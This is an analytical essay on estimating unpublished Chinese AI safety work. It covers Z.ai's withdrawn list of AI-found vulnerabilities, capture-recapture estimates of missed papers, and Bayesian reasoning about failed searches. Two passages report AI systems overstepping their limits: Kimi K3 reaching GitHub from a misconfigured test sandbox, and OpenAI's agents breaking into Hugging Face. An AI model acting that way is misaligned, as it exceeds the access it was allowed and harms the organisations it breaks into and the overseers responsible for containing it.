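Other work is public at first and then becomes harder to find. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai launched the Security Disclosure Ledger, a list of AI-found software vulnerabilities that it later took down. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives a total of 2,436 vulnerabilities. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, they were in 269 open-source projects, and only 53 of the vulnerabilities were public at launch. Z.ai was withholding the rest while it notified the projects.

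According to Colville, Z.ai claimed that the ledger listed only vulnerabilities that were already public, so it may have given details of the 53 and only a total for the others.

An analyst could have counted the ledger as one disclosure, 53 or 2,436. Zero is also defensible, because finding flaws in other people's software isn't research on making AI safe, though it is evidence of a potentially dangerous capability. Now that the ledger is gone, its contents are harder to establish. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high severity, while My Big Plunge describes 1,097 as medium to high.

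Future findings may still become public through state vulnerability databases, but nobody will be able to identify Z.ai's unless the entries name the model that found each flaw.

### Never made public

Chinese companies appear to do safety work they don't publish. Colville writes that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests, which implies that they run some. According to My Big Plunge, Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to do more safety evaluation and hardening. The Cognitive Revolution reports that companies talk to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, weekly and sometimes daily. It also mentions an unnamed large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read the American debate about AI safety and write a daily report.

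These signs can't be turned into a count because they have no fixed relationship to the amount of research. Two weeks of evaluation could mean one engineer rerunning an old benchmark or 30 people designing new tests. The company that follows the American debate may do no research of its own. Much of the contact with the regulator presumably concerns political content.

Knowing how many people work on safety wouldn't be enough to estimate internal work either. A department of 50 people might finish ten studies a year or 50, and some of its staff might work on data quality, as most of ByteDance's new safety department seems to. Some of the studies might also be published later, so an analyst who added an estimate of internal work to a count of papers would count those studies twice.

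Outsiders can also be wrong about what a company knows. Colville reports that in August the American start-up Frontier Security tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a misconfigured sandbox that could reach a few websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot hasn't written about this behaviour, and the outside test doesn't show whether the company had studied it privately or never looked.

Z.ai's withheld vulnerabilities are a rare case in which outsiders know how many items are unpublished, and they know only because the company announced the total. There were 2,383 when the ledger launched.

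### Capture–recapture

It is easier to estimate how many published papers the searchers missed, using a method called capture–recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of fish numbers. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and lets them go. If a third of the marked fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about a third of all the fish.

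With papers, two databases take the place of the two catches:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of relevant papers in the two databases, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose database A has 300 papers, database B has 200, and they share 100. B contains a third of A's papers. If B also contains a third of all relevant papers, the total is 600, which is 300 × 200 ÷ 100. Together the databases hold 400 distinct papers, so about 200 are in neither.

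The result also gives each database's recall, which is otherwise hard to estimate. A found 50% of the 600 papers and B found 33%.

The estimate is less reliable when the overlap is small. With 100 shared papers, the standard deviation is about 34, so chance alone would rarely move the estimate by more than 70. If the databases shared only five papers, the formula would give 12,000, and one more shared paper would reduce that to 10,000. If A contained all of B's papers, the formula would imply that A had missed nothing, which Webster and Kemp warn can be false.

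Medical researchers have used capture–recapture to check systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* compared a search of Medline, a medical database, with a hand search of one diabetes journal. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* applied the method to a review of 40 articles on trauma care and estimated that the review had missed three, with a 95% confidence interval of zero to six. *Estimating the Horizon of Articles to Decide When to Stop Searching* (Kastner, Straus and Goldsmith, 2007) tested the method as a way to decide when to stop looking.

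Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, checked the method against a later, much longer list. They took two 2007 reviews of research on finding communities in networks. One cited 43 relevant papers and the other 55, with 20 in common, which implies a total of about 118, give or take 14. A 2010 review listed 112 papers from before 2008. Loe and Jensen call the agreement "surprisingly good", but it is weaker support than it looks because Fortunato, who wrote the 2010 review, had also co-written one of the earlier ones, so papers he didn't know about could be missing from both of his reviews.

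### Why English preprints would make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that every paper is equally likely to be found and that a paper's presence in one database doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. Two databases that both rely on English preprints would break these assumptions.

Suppose the 600 papers in the example are all English preprints, and another 300 papers exist only in Chinese journals. Neither database includes those 300, so n1, n2 and m stay the same. The formula still gives 600, although the true total is 900.

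The estimate may be too low even for the preprints, because both databases will tend to find the well-known ones. In this invented case, 200 of the 600 preprints are well known and 400 are obscure:

| | Well known | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints that exist | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Found by database A | 180 (90%) | 120 (30%) | 300 |
| Found by database B | 140 (70%) | 60 (15%) | 200 |
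| Found by both | 126 | 18 | 144 |

The databases are the same size as before but now share 144 papers instead of 100, so the formula gives only 417. If one database's staff copied papers from the other, the overlap would grow and the estimate would fall further. Loe and Jensen recommend treating the result as a minimum when some papers are easier to find than others.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If software fails to match 20 of the 100 shared papers in the original example, perhaps because their titles changed between preprint and publication, the estimated total rises from 600 to 750. Papers that don't belong have a similar effect, since they make one list longer without adding much to the overlap.

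It is unclear whether anyone has applied capture–recapture to Chinese safety research. Concordia AI and ETO give totals without such an estimate, and combining their databases would be difficult. Most of ETO's papers fall outside Concordia AI's definition, so analysts would first have to read ETO's Chinese papers from the chosen months and keep only those that meet Concordia AI's rules. Even then, the estimate would probably be too low because both databases include many English preprints.

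A better second source would be the publication lists of randomly chosen Chinese professors. These lists should include work in either language, whether or not it is well known. They wouldn't cover company researchers, and analysts can't estimate the amount of unpublished work by comparing any two databases.

### When silence is evidence of no work

SemiAnalysis warned that a missing safety result doesn't prove that a company ran no test. But it can still make a test less likely. Analysts can work out by how much in four steps:

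1. Estimate how likely it was, before the search, that the work existed.
2. Estimate how likely the researchers were to have published it by now if they had done it.
3. Estimate how likely the search was to find it if they had published it.
4. Work out how often the search would come up empty with and without the work, and compare.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a company has tested whether its model can help with biological weapons. Of 100 such companies, 50 would have run the test. The table shows what happens if a search finds 90% of published results.

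| | If 80% of testers publish | If 20% of testers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that ran the test | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, published a result | 40 | 10 |
| Result found by the search | 36 | 9 |
| Ran the test, but no result found | 14 | 41 |
| Didn't run the test | 50 | 50 |
| **Chance that a company with no result ran the test** | **14 in 64 (22%)** | **41 in 91 (45%)** |

A search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the work existed from 50% to 22% if testers usually publish, but only to 45% if they usually don't. If p is the chance before the search that the work existed, and q is the chance that the search would have found it if it did, the new chance is p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq), which equals p when q is zero. This formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities.

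Searching in the wrong language can bring q close to zero. The Cognitive Revolution found no English coverage of the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub, only the university's own announcement in Chinese. Someone searching only in English could have wrongly concluded that the hub didn't exist.

How much a failed search shows also depends on how long ago the work was presented. In July, analysts could conclude little from their failed search for the Shanghai paper, because researchers often present work before posting it. If the paper had still been missing after two years, it would have been reasonable to suspect that the team had dropped the project or decided to keep it private.

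A lack of university papers on a subject is generally better evidence than a lack of company papers that few people are working on it. Chinese professors and students need publications for their careers, so if none of them has published on a subject for several years, few are probably working on it. Companies have less need to publish. If nine companies have published nothing, the evidence also isn't necessarily nine times as strong as it would be for one, because they may all be following the same official guidance.

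When an incident affects another organisation, either the developer or the victim can make it public. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the public first learned of it from Hugging Face. The more people who could report an incident, the more their silence suggests that nothing happened. Colville thinks that both developers and victims are less likely to go public in China, so silence there would be weaker evidence that nothing happened.

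Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul never published the frontier risk management frameworks they had promised. If they felt free to publish, breaking that promise would be strong evidence that they had no frameworks. But Labenz's best guess, according to The Cognitive Revolution, is that they see setting standards as the government's job and would consider it overstepping to publish their own. A company with that view would publish nothing, whether it had written a framework for internal use or left the matter to officials.
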